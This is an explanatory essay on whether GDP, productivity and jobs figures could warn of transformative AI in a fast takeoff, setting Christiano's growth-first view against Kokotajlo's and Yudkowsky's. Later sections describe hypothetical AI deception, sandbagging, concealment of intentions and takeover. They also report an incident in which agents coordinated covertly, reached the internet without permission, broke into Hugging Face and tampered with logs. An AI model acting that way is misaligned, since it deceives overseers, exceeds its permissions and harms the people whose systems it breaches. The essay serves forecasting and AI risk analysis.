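# Can lagging economic statistics warn of transformative AI in a fast takeoff?

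## What the statistics measure, what a takeoff is, and what counts as a warning

Economic statistics are estimates of what an economy produced, how many people it employed and how prices moved over a past period. Governments publish them on a fixed schedule, and central banks, investors and legislators use them to judge when the economy has changed enough to act. Some economists and AI researchers expect AI to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They disagree about whether the official figures would show this early enough to be useful.

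Suppose that AI companies automated their own research next year, so that AI systems designed, ran and reviewed the experiments behind the next generation of systems. Could anyone outside those companies learn of it in time from the monthly US jobs report or the quarterly release on gross domestic product? The companies have already automated part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year, to August 2026. Yet *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's scorecard of twelve economic series, found no decisive evidence of a transformation in its 1 July 2026 update. Both findings can be right, because a few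 companies can change how they work without moving a national total.

### What the figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Real GDP strips out changes in prices, and "growth" normally means growth in real GDP. World output, also called gross world product (GWP), is the sum of all countries' GDP. Because GDP counts things at their prices, a technology can greatly increase the output of something while barely raising GDP. For example, according to a comment beneath an interview by the podcast host Wiblin, people make vastly more AI-generated video and art than they did ten years ago, but each piece costs so little that the total adds almost nothing to GDP. Statisticians try to correct for price and quality, with mixed success.

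Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises more or less mechanically if machines take over tasks while output keeps growing. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain, and economists get it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in hours)

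If output and capital both grow by 3%, hours grow by 1% and capital earns 40% of income, then labour productivity grows by about 2% and TFP by 3 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 1.2%. Since TFP is a remainder, any error in the other terms ends up in it.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its jobs report on two surveys. A survey of employers measures payroll employment, the number of jobs at firms and public bodies outside farming. A survey of households measures the unemployment rate, the share of the labour force without a job and looking for one. The Labor Department also publishes a weekly count of new claims for unemployment insurance.

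Economists sort such series by when they turn relative to the business cycle, the economy's swings between expansion and recession. Leading indicators, such as building permits or new factory orders, tend to turn before the economy does. Coincident indicators, such as payroll employment and industrial production, turn with it. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards.

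These labels depend on what one is trying to track. Payroll employment moves with a recession, but it would trail an advance in AI, because employers would have to buy the new system and reorganise work around it before they hired fewer people. The AI forecaster Kokotajlo makes the same point about output in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that faster growth would be an effect of AI capabilities, so extrapolating GDP to predict AI is like extrapolating global temperature to predict future fossil fuel use. GDP, productivity and employment are therefore all lagging indicators of AI. The Stanford lab deliberately chose such measures because it prefers direct evidence of economic impact to signals that might move earlier but are more speculative.

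### Transformative AI, takeoff and the decisive event

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers measure this in different ways. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast its arrival for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it in the podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (AXRP, 2021) as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. The factor of ten comes from the Industrial Revolution, when growth in world output rose from roughly 0.1% to roughly 1% a year. Ten times today's growth of 2–3% would be 20–30% a year, fast enough to double output in under four years.

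Her written definition, which Kokotajlo quotes, says growth would speed up that much if people used the software everywhere it would be profitable. Software could therefore qualify as transformative on the day its developers finish it, even if no published figure has changed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy, which must be a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a far shorter time. Its main example is an economy in which the need for labour no longer limits output. On this definition transformative AI has not arrived until the economy is changing, so economic statistics are unlikely to miss it but also unlikely to show it early. After software meets Cotra's definition, it must still spread into everyday use by firms and households, a process called diffusion, before the economy meets the lab's. One of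 Kokotajlo's scenarios allows several years for diffusion, counted from a technology's first demonstration until its use is wide enough to show up in world output.

Takeoff is the period in which AI's effects go from modest to overwhelming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Kokotajlo sets out these ranges on a page for the research group AI Impacts. Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, call a takeoff fast if it takes months and slow if it takes years.

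Definitions of takeoff also have different starting points. Bostrom timed the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy focuses more on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AI that can do nearly any cognitive task. If takeoff starts at human-level AI and lasts days, a quarterly release probably won't fall within it, but Davidson's period includes years in which growth might already be picking up.

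The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, which Bostrom would have called moderate, capabilities jump within months to about a year, without an earlier four-year doubling. The claim that a slow takeoff would show up in GDP is therefore true almost by definition. It is unclear whether gradual progress in AI would produce a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes how it might not, because AI could improve steadily while the part of the economy it drives stays too small to matter until just before it takes over.

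An intelligence explosion is a possible cause of a fast takeoff. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better successor (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Automating AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Ord uses the term recursive self-improvement for any process in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

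The decisive event is a development after which people have lost most of their ability to change the outcome. Kokotajlo calls it the point of no return and defines it more narrowly, as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI. He adds that it probably won't be a single day and could come well before anything that looks like a catastrophe, for instance when developers deploy a dangerous system or finish training it. This makes the event hard to date even in hindsight. It is still the right deadline for a warning, because a warning is useful only while people can act on it.

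### The timing test

Count from the day a capability first exists. A statistic gives warning of what that capability will lead to only if

diffusion time + publication time + time to tell signal from noise + response time < time to the decisive event

Diffusion time lasts until the economy has changed. Publication time is the wait for a figure that covers the change. It then takes months to tell whether the figure is a blip, and governments or companies need more time after that to act. Publication time and the months spent ruling out a blip together make up the detection delay, the time from a real change in the economy to when the published figures clearly show it.

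The noise term can hide even very fast growth in AI. An AI sector that makes up 1% of output and doubles every year adds about one percentage point to overall growth in its first year and about two in its second, and an ordinary good year can add as much.

The Stanford tracker shows how caution about false alarms can weaken an early signal. For each series, its researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, simulate how the series might have moved since then if the trend had gone flat after 2010, and compare a one-year moving average of the real data with the simulations. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild evidence. The averaging guards against blips, but it also means that a sudden jump in a quarterly series initially counts for only a quarter of its size.

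Even so, false alarms remain likely. If nothing had changed and the twelve series were independent, the chance that at least one would be rated "strong" at a given update would be about 46%. Several series overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. In July 2026, capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets were both rated "strong". The lab describes both as continuing a historical upward trend. Its test compares them with their 2010 level, so a long, steady rise can be rated "strong" without any recent change in trend. Output, labour productivity and TFP were all rated "neutral".

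To illustrate the test, suppose diffusion takes 12 months, publication 1, telling signal from noise 6, and response 12. The figures are then clear in month 19 and the response is complete in month 31. In the interview with Wiblin, Cotra says the window before events run out of control might last twelve months, two years or six years. With a twelve-month window, the figures become clear seven months too late. With a two-year window, they become clear five months before the decisive event, which is still too late because the response takes twelve. With a six-year window, there is ample time. Instant publication would save only one month.

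Allowing only a year for the response is also optimistic. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Preparing in advance shortens the response time, the only term in the sum that governments control directly.

A warning is a clear signal that arrives with enough time left to respond, while a clear signal that arrives too late for that, whether shortly before the decisive event or after it, is confirmation. Clearer signals tend to arrive later. Cotra, talking to Wiblin about which signals AI companies should report, described faster discovery inside the companies as "a very late but also very clear signal", and that measure is much closer to the research than anything in the national accounts.

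Silence is the case in which the figures never show the change. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an extreme version in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about takeoff speeds. He expects world GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. Silence can also have a harmless cause. Cotra recounts the argument of economists who expect AI to sustain growth without raising it, because electricity, television and computers all arrived while growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year. GDP releases would show the same steady growth in either case.

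The test as written starts counting both delays on the same day, which is valid only if the same capability drives growth and brings on the decisive event. Kokotajlo points out that these may be different capabilities with different lags. If the economically useful ones come years earlier, there is more time for growth to show up in the statistics before the decisive event, though slow enough diffusion can use up all of that extra time.

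The main views differ over the size of that head start and of the terms in the sum. Christiano expects weaker AI to speed up growth for some years before any system can bring about a decisive event, so the statistics would give warning. Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky think the decisive event could easily come while growth still looks ordinary, in which case the statistics would at most confirm it afterwards. On the slow-adoption view, firms and institutions will adopt even very capable AI so gradually that its effects, including harmful ones, will spread over many years, leaving time for them to show up in the statistics.

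## The view that growth speeds up first and gives warning

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a very powerful one. The incredibly powerful AI might make world output grow by 100% a year, and the very powerful one by only 50%. He expects the gap between them to last years, rather than months or decades. If so, growth would already have risen above its normal range, and most people would have noticed, by the time the most powerful systems arrived. He uses output as an indicator of the other things AI might do, such as giving its owners a large military advantage.

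The word "slow" is misleading here, because growth of 50% a year would be faster than anything the world economy has recorded. Christiano says a slow takeoff means that AI has a larger impact, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky responded to the essay and called that phrasing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's big effects later, counting from today. Christiano is counting back from the arrival of superintelligence, which is what matters for a warning.

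### The definition in growth rates

Christiano's definition requires a full four-year period in which world output doubles to end before the first one-year doubling begins. Without that order, the condition would rule out almost nothing, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a longer period in which it doubles. Christiano applies the same ratio to other lengths of time, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

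An economy that doubles in n years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/n) − 1:

| Time to double | Annual growth | Growth in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 0.7% |
| 8 years | 9% | 2.2% |
| 4 years | 19% | 4.4% |
| 2 years | 41% | 9% |
| 1 year | 100% | 19% |

The first row is roughly the world's recent pace. An economy growing steadily at the rate in the third row would grow about six times as much in a quarter as it does now, and the change would be clear without a careful statistical test.

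However, Christiano's definition allows growth to be uneven. Output doubles in four years if it grows by 10%, 15%, 22% and 31%, which would give several years of increasingly obvious warning. It also doubles if it grows by 3%, 3%, 3% and 83%. If it then doubled again in the fifth year, this would still be a slow takeoff by his definition, even though annual growth had looked normal until the year before. His argument about weaker systems implies something closer to the first path, but a takeoff can be "slow" in the defined sense without giving much warning.

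### Why weaker systems should matter first

The argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so someone will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would affect the world almost as much. Christiano thinks this pattern has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Competition strengthens the case that growth speeds up first. If a slightly better system would earn large profits, many companies have a reason to build and sell it rather than wait for a perfect one. If a project spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year, every rival would have overlooked a hundredfold annual return. Such oversights happen, but they get less likely as more people and money go into looking for such returns.

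Selling a product takes time, though, and better AI might replace each generation before firms had put it to use. In a comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo recounts Christiano's reply that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but was not persuaded.

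Regulation could also hold weaker systems back. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, where designing one in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes up most of the time. Competition between countries would put pressure on governments to loosen such rules. A planning rule that slows growth by a fraction of a percentage point can survive for decades, but it would be harder to defend if a neighbouring country were growing by 20% a year. That pressure only starts once some country has grown that fast, so it better explains how a boom would spread than how it would begin.

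The second half of the argument is weaker than the first. Yudkowsky grants that precursors nearly always exist, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology has far less than 95% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical at the University of Chicago, the pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. In these cases the useful effect appeared only past a threshold.

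Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are similar, yet only humans built a civilisation. If the AI just before the transformative one were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless and would not show up in economic statistics. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI systems for it, and progress tends to be smooth on whatever measure people are trying to improve. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to a brain shaped for chimpanzee life produced abilities that generalised to physics and engineering, so such a design is possible and AI developers may come across one.

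Neither side can settle this from biology. The commercial record is better evidence, and it favours Christiano. Companies have sold imperfect general-purpose AI for years, whereas a chimpanzee-like system would have earned nothing. But this evidence covers only the systems built so far, so it can't rule out a later threshold.

Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance at the time of the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He later raised that to 40–50% in a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. He put nearly all of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and less than 10% on a sudden leap with little before it.

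### What the historical record contains

Past accelerations are another way to check this view. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examined whether the world economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It used Wikipedia's estimates of world output, most of which come from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and checked each date.

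They found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. Data for the second case are so sparse that the researchers had to extrapolate. Output had grown by $0.6 billion in the preceding 15,000 years, and at that rate the $1.8 billion needed for a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. The doubling in the three centuries after 1300 was nearly a third exception, but output had doubled once in the 1,200 years up to 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was also recovery, because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

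Every acceleration since 3000 BC, including the Industrial Revolution, therefore followed Christiano's pattern. This supports his view, but there are few independent cases, and estimates centuries apart would miss a sudden jump between two dates. The older exception also matters because it coincides with the start of agriculture, one of the very few changes on the scale that forecasters expect from AI.

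In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo and a commenter discussed how visible such an acceleration would be to people living through it. Kokotajlo had claimed that Europe's overseas conquests came before growth took off. The commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Population in what is now the United Kingdom, a rough guide to output in that period, grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought.

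The commenter then shrank the episode to a modern timescale. US output would double in 15 years, at nearly 5% a year, and then again in seven, at about 10%. A cautious observer would conclude that the economy had entered a new era of growth only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo suggested that if a pandemic or crisis had come first, respectable economists could attribute the boom to catch-up and noise until about year five of the seven. So even if growth speeds up first, people can take years to be persuaded. Modern statistics are far better than medieval ones, but they don't show why growth has risen.

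### When AI is a small part of a large economy

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI can stay too small a part of the economy to show up in GDP until just before it dominates. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI output grows.

Suppose the rest of the economy produces 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI initially produces 1. Total output is the sum of the two. The table compares what happens if AI output triples every year with what happens if it grows fivefold every year.

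| Year | AI output (tripling) | Growth in total | AI output (fivefold) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 5 | 7% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% | 25 | 21% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 125 | 79% |
| 4 | 81 | 42% | 625 | 215% |
| 5 | 243 | 85% | 3,125 | 340% |

With tripling, the first twelve months in which output doubles begin a little after year 4. Total output rises by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years before that, so this is a slow takeoff. With fivefold growth, the first such twelve months begin soon after year 2, and output has risen by only about 49% in the preceding four years. This is a fast takeoff, even though AI grows at a constant rate throughout.

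Christiano's reply to the post puts the boundary at threefold growth, and simple algebra shows why. Hold the rest of the economy at 1, and let AI output be a and grow by a factor k each year. Total output doubles over the next year when

1 + ka = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(k − 2)

At that point the total is 1 + a, or (k − 1)/(k − 2). Four years earlier, AI was negligible and the total was about 1, so output has already doubled if (k − 1)/(k − 2) is at least 2, meaning k is at most 3. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, this limit rises to about 3.2.

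In the same example, the warning runs from the moment when output has grown by 6% over the past twelve months, twice the normal rate, to the start of the first year in which output doubles. That is about 34 months if AI triples each year, about 16 if it grows fivefold and about 7 if it grows tenfold. In the earlier illustration of the timing test, publication, ruling out a blip and responding took 19 months in total. If the start of the doubling year stands in for the decisive event, only the tripling case leaves enough time.

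When Christiano replied, he thought that AI output was growing more than threefold a year, which on this simple model would mean a fast takeoff, but he gave several reasons to expect a slower one. The main one is complementarity, meaning that humans and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. If AI that sells for 5 also lets workers elsewhere produce 5 more, first-year growth in the fivefold case is about 11% instead of 7%, and the signal comes earlier. One source of complementarity is that AI can only handle tasks up to a certain length, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. He also expected AI's growth to slow down, because part of it came from rapid rises in investment that companies could not sustain, and because research needs computers and experiments as well as labour.

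His reply also gives reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Most AI systems might work on AI research, whereas only a small minority of people do. If half of all AI output went back into AI research, progress could start to accelerate when AI did the work of millions of people, about a thousandth of the world's workforce, and GDP would barely have moved. Very high pay for AI researchers would narrow this gap between AI progress and GDP, because GDP includes their work at cost. He expected that pay to be at least ten times the typical wage and perhaps a hundred times, but he doubted that AI companies would take in a large share of GDP before transformative AI arrived.

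One commenter disagreed with Christiano and thought complementarity was low enough to ignore. On that assumption, the simple sum in the table is about right, and the statistics give warning only if AI output grows about threefold a year or less. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, he considered a slow takeoff very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

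### When AI makes things cheap

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that GDP is a useful indicator of an AI takeoff. US real GDP has grown roughly sixfold since 1960, which seemed to him far too little for a country that has since gained laptops, smartphones and the internet. He argues that real GDP at recent prices mostly measures the production of goods that technology has not revolutionised, because very cheap goods, like AI-generated video, hardly count. He concludes that the smoothness of GDP is basically no guide to the smoothness of an AI takeoff. Even after a massive jump in AI, real GDP would be calculated at prices from after the jump, and there would probably still be something expensive that AI had not transformed.

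For example, suppose an economy produces only software and housing, and people buy 50 units of each at $1 per unit, so output is $100. AI then makes software a hundred times cheaper and people use ten times as much of it, while housing stays the same. Measured at the old prices, output rises from $100 to $550, or by 450%. Measured at the new prices, it rises from $50.50 to $55, or by only about 9%.

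Wentworth himself notes that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates the official figures, stopped using one fixed set of prices in 1996. It now compares each year with the next, takes a geometric average of growth at the two years' prices, and links the results in a chain. In the example the chained figure is 145%, which nobody would call smooth. But the result changes if the same improvement happens again and again:

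| Improvement | Spending on software beforehand | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Chained growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $50 of $100 | 450% | 9% | 145% |
| Second | $5 of $55 | 82% | 0.9% | 35% |
| Third | $0.50 of $50.50 | 9% | 0.09% | 4% |
| Fourth | $0.05 of $50.05 | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Each row has the same technical progress, a hundredfold fall in price and a tenfold rise in use, but the fourth improvement adds less to measured growth than an ordinary year does. Chaining resolves Wentworth's objection for goods that still take a large share of spending, but not for goods that have already become cheap. The result also depends on demand. If people had used a hundred times as much software when its price fell a hundredfold, they would have kept spending half their money on it, and the chained index would have risen tenfold at every step.

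A commenter beneath Wentworth's essay thinks GDP should give little weight to cheap goods. The transistors of 1960 ran banking systems and planned trajectories for moon missions, while many of today's play videos, so a billion more transistors are worth less than the first thousand, but people still need houses. This is a fair defence of GDP as a measure of what matters to buyers, but a weaker one of GDP as a measure of what a technology can do, which is how Christiano wants to use it.

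The same commenter imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out very expensive and gets cheaper over time, GDP rises a lot, because statisticians value the growing sales at close to the earlier, higher price. If a company sold the same pill for almost nothing from the start, it would add little to output and could wipe out much of the healthcare industry, so measured growth might turn negative. The commenter concluded that using GDP growth to measure progress assumes a slow takeoff, since it tracks progress well only when a technology spreads gradually.

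Valuing everything at the prices people paid before the change would partly solve the problem, because it would capture how strange the new world looked to them. But it would also exaggerate trivial changes. If someone found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that ran on it, GDP measured at the old price of caviar would rise enormously while daily life stayed much the same.

Christiano's forecast depends a lot on what the weaker systems do. AI that cheaply built houses or cared for the elderly would lower the cost of things people spend much of their income on, and this would show up in chained GDP. AI that mainly produced more software, text and images could improve enormously with little effect on chained GDP, because people already get much of this for almost nothing.

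## The view that decisive events come first and the statistics only confirm them

Christiano's forecast assumes that firms will put weaker AI systems to work and raise output before stronger systems arrive. Kokotajlo agrees that this could happen, but in his 2020 essay he argues that the decisive event is reasonably likely to come first, possibly by years. If so, people would see a jump in GDP only after they had lost most of their influence over the outcome.

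### Two effects, two lags

He treats faster growth as an effect of AI because he doubts that anything else could cause it within about twenty years. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing seem unlikely to. Robots might, but only because AI had got better at seeing, moving and following instructions. A decisive event would also be an effect of AI, and both it and faster growth would come some time after the capabilities that caused them.

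Let G be the date when AI can do whatever faster growth requires, and g the time it then takes for growth to speed up. Let D be the date when AI can bring about a decisive event, and d the time until the event happens. The decisive event comes first if

D + d < G + g, which is the same as D − G < g − d

The left side of the second version is the head start of the economically useful AI, and the right side is the extra time the economy needs to react. Suppose the useful AI arrives today and takes five years to spread, while the dangerous AI arrives in three years and takes six months to have its effect. The decisive event then happens after three and a half years and growth speeds up after five, despite the useful AI's three-year head start.

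Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects growth to speed up at the same time as the decisive event has to show that the capabilities behind each are closely related and that the lags are similar. That seems right, but the same uncertainty counts against anyone who is sure the decisive event will come first. Kokotajlo accepts this, saying his arguments aren't conclusive and the event might come just as growth speeds up or even years later.

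He has since gone further, writing that the decisive event will probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. If the second claim is true, GDP statistics are least useful in the cases where people most need a warning.

One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous, so some extra growth should come before any decisive event. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require AI to automate a large share of the tasks people do, say 30%, and that by then AI could plausibly make at least one decisive event possible. He has a point, because growth depends on the sum of many uses, while a single dangerous use can be enough for a decisive event. But the 30% is only an illustration, and a smaller share might already show up in the statistics. If AI took over 10% of working hours and output stayed the same, output per hour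 would rise by 11%. Spread over four years, that would add nearly 3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to miss. Spread over fifteen years, it would add 0.7 points a year, which could be mistaken for normal variation.

### How the event could come before the growth

In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, all the important skills turn out to be closely related. AI goes from doing nothing important to doing everything badly and expensively, and then to doing everything well and cheaply. Economic growth would speed up shortly after the decisive event, too late to matter.

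In another scenario, AI takes political or military control of the parts of the world that matter. The skills for this may be easier to develop than the skills for speeding up a whole economy, and they may be affordable sooner. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and a system that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction even though it is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Running it for a year would cost about $365 million, or roughly 0.001% of US GDP. Speeding up the economy also means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo says wars are often quicker than that, though he concedes they are often slower too.

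An AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended may not need to take control. It might only have to convince the people in charge that its safety training worked and that those asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Many respected people would already be saying so. After that, delay would favor the AI. A company that dismisses the risks could cause a similar outcome by using weaker AI tools to win the argument about them.

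Other scenarios don't involve a takeover. Superpowers in a new cold war might keep their best AI off the market. AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer solve the problems AI creates. Or someone might cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Kokotajlo notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

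He argues that having several scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. It does, but by less than the length of the list suggests, because many of them require AI to be very good at persuading people. These include political takeover, silencing critics, winning the argument for a reckless company and damaging public debate. If officials turned out to be hard to persuade, all of these scenarios would become less likely.

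### From 3% growth to 300%

Kokotajlo describes one case at more length, in which a new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, but a deceptive human-level AI needs much less time to neutralise its opposition. Developers invent robots and self-driving cars years before they build that AI. By the time it exists, everyone is already alarmed, because weaker systems are earning huge profits, research is accelerating and there have been smaller accidents. Soon after the decisive event, AI research accelerates out of control. By the time the robots are widely used, far stranger technology already exists, and annual growth in world output goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%.

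At 300% annual growth, output quadruples in a year and rises about 41% in a quarter. One GDP release would remove all doubt about the takeoff, but people would have lost control before it came out. They would have had earlier warnings from products, research and accidents.

In a second, opposite case, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is better at science and at predicting people than at handling objects, and is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. But running one copy around the clock costs about $88 million a year, so few employers would replace staff with it, and it needs more computing power before it can do much in the world. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but the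 years of visibly rising growth all come after the decisive event.

Kokotajlo therefore wants a different definition of a slow takeoff. He would ask what the period before the decisive event is like:

- whether smaller AI failures occur that people can learn from
- whether the leading systems differ from one another, or are all copies of one model
- whether many more people are worried about the risks
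- whether many projects are making progress, or only a few
- whether the world is changing quickly and strangely

He admits that this is less precise than a growth rate, but thinks measuring the right thing matters more than precision. In practice, two observers could disagree about whether enough people were worried in a given year, and by then nobody would know how close the decisive event was. The one concrete replacement he endorses is the stock-market value of leading AI companies, which he considers significantly better than world GDP but still not great. He also takes forecasting platforms seriously.

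### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships, ports and forts dominated the oceans and much of the coasts of Africa and Asia. He argues that it was fairly clear by then which culture would dominate the world, whereas in 1000 it had been unclear which would, if any, and that people elsewhere could do little to change it. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually said to have started in 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

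Christiano has described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years of change from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700, as the British population figures suggest. World population growth had also doubled, from about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 to 0.18% between 1500 and 1700. Spain fits his objection less well, because its population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year over the same two periods, even though it conquered much of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because it was the first date when an observer could reasonably have said that growth had changed, and that Europe's dominance was settled by then. He agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world output, since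 growth would probably speed up there first.

He cautions against relying heavily on the analogy. Colonial history has no clear counterpart to an AI that escapes its developers' control. Perhaps the internet is already the equivalent of the sailing ships, and AI will be the steam engine. The precedent does show that power can shift before output does, and that different technologies can drive the two shifts, since ships and guns came well before steam. But the shift took about two centuries, so it is weak evidence about what happens within a year or two.

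### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky (2021) forecasts that growth will stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, which is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's. On this forecast, growth never reaches 30%, let alone 300%, while people are alive to measure it.

Part of his case is about regulation. He says governments could already double output by allowing far more housing and opening their borders, but they don't, and he expects them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before human-level AI, but most barriers to trade and migration have little to do with language. He suggests that the company that ends the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years later.

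The rest of his case is about thresholds in AI itself. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, but grows if the average is 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave the same way, so a tiny technical advance could have an enormous effect. Deception might have a threshold too. An AI that could hide only 95% of its intentions from its operators would have reason not to act until it could hide all of them.

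Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose intelligence doubles every six months. It has an IQ of 200 and thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. That is two doublings away, so its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less able than it is. Economic growth would look disappointing during that year, just when the danger was rising fastest. But customers would move to a rival system that did its best, so hiding would hold back growth only if every leading AI did it or no rival was close behind.

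Christiano doubts that regulation could block everything. AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and he thinks it improbable that every government would refuse. He also argues that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, years before, and the earlier system would have started the process. He adds that if the world could end out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear out of nowhere. He concluded that regulation and institutional sluggishness are why Yudkowsky doesn't expect such products.

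Developments in software since then support parts of both arguments. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Adoption can take about a year where regulation doesn't block it and the user is also the developer. This supports Christiano's claim that firms can adopt AI quickly, but it also fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the big changes will come where regulation is light, as it is in AI research.

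### Automation inside the companies

Unlike most of the scenarios above, the argument of Chan and colleagues doesn't require AI to deceive or overpower anyone. They think AI companies may automate AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, automating it would give a company a large competitive edge, and the companies have unmatched data on how they work. The companies use new systems internally first, so they could automate a substantial part of their research without outsiders seeing it.

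California, New York and the EU have adopted disclosure rules for developers of advanced AI, but Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or doesn't specify which indicators they must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is uneven.

The claim that decisive events could happen unseen is weaker than the claim that they are happening unseen. Anthropic's figures are public, but that is because the company chose to publish them, and it could stop.

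An incident in 2026 is an example of what outsiders do see. Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal AI agents were each supposed to work alone on cybersecurity tests. Instead they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. OpenAI published an account in July. This is the kind of smaller failure on Kokotajlo's list, and it would not have shown up in any economic statistic.

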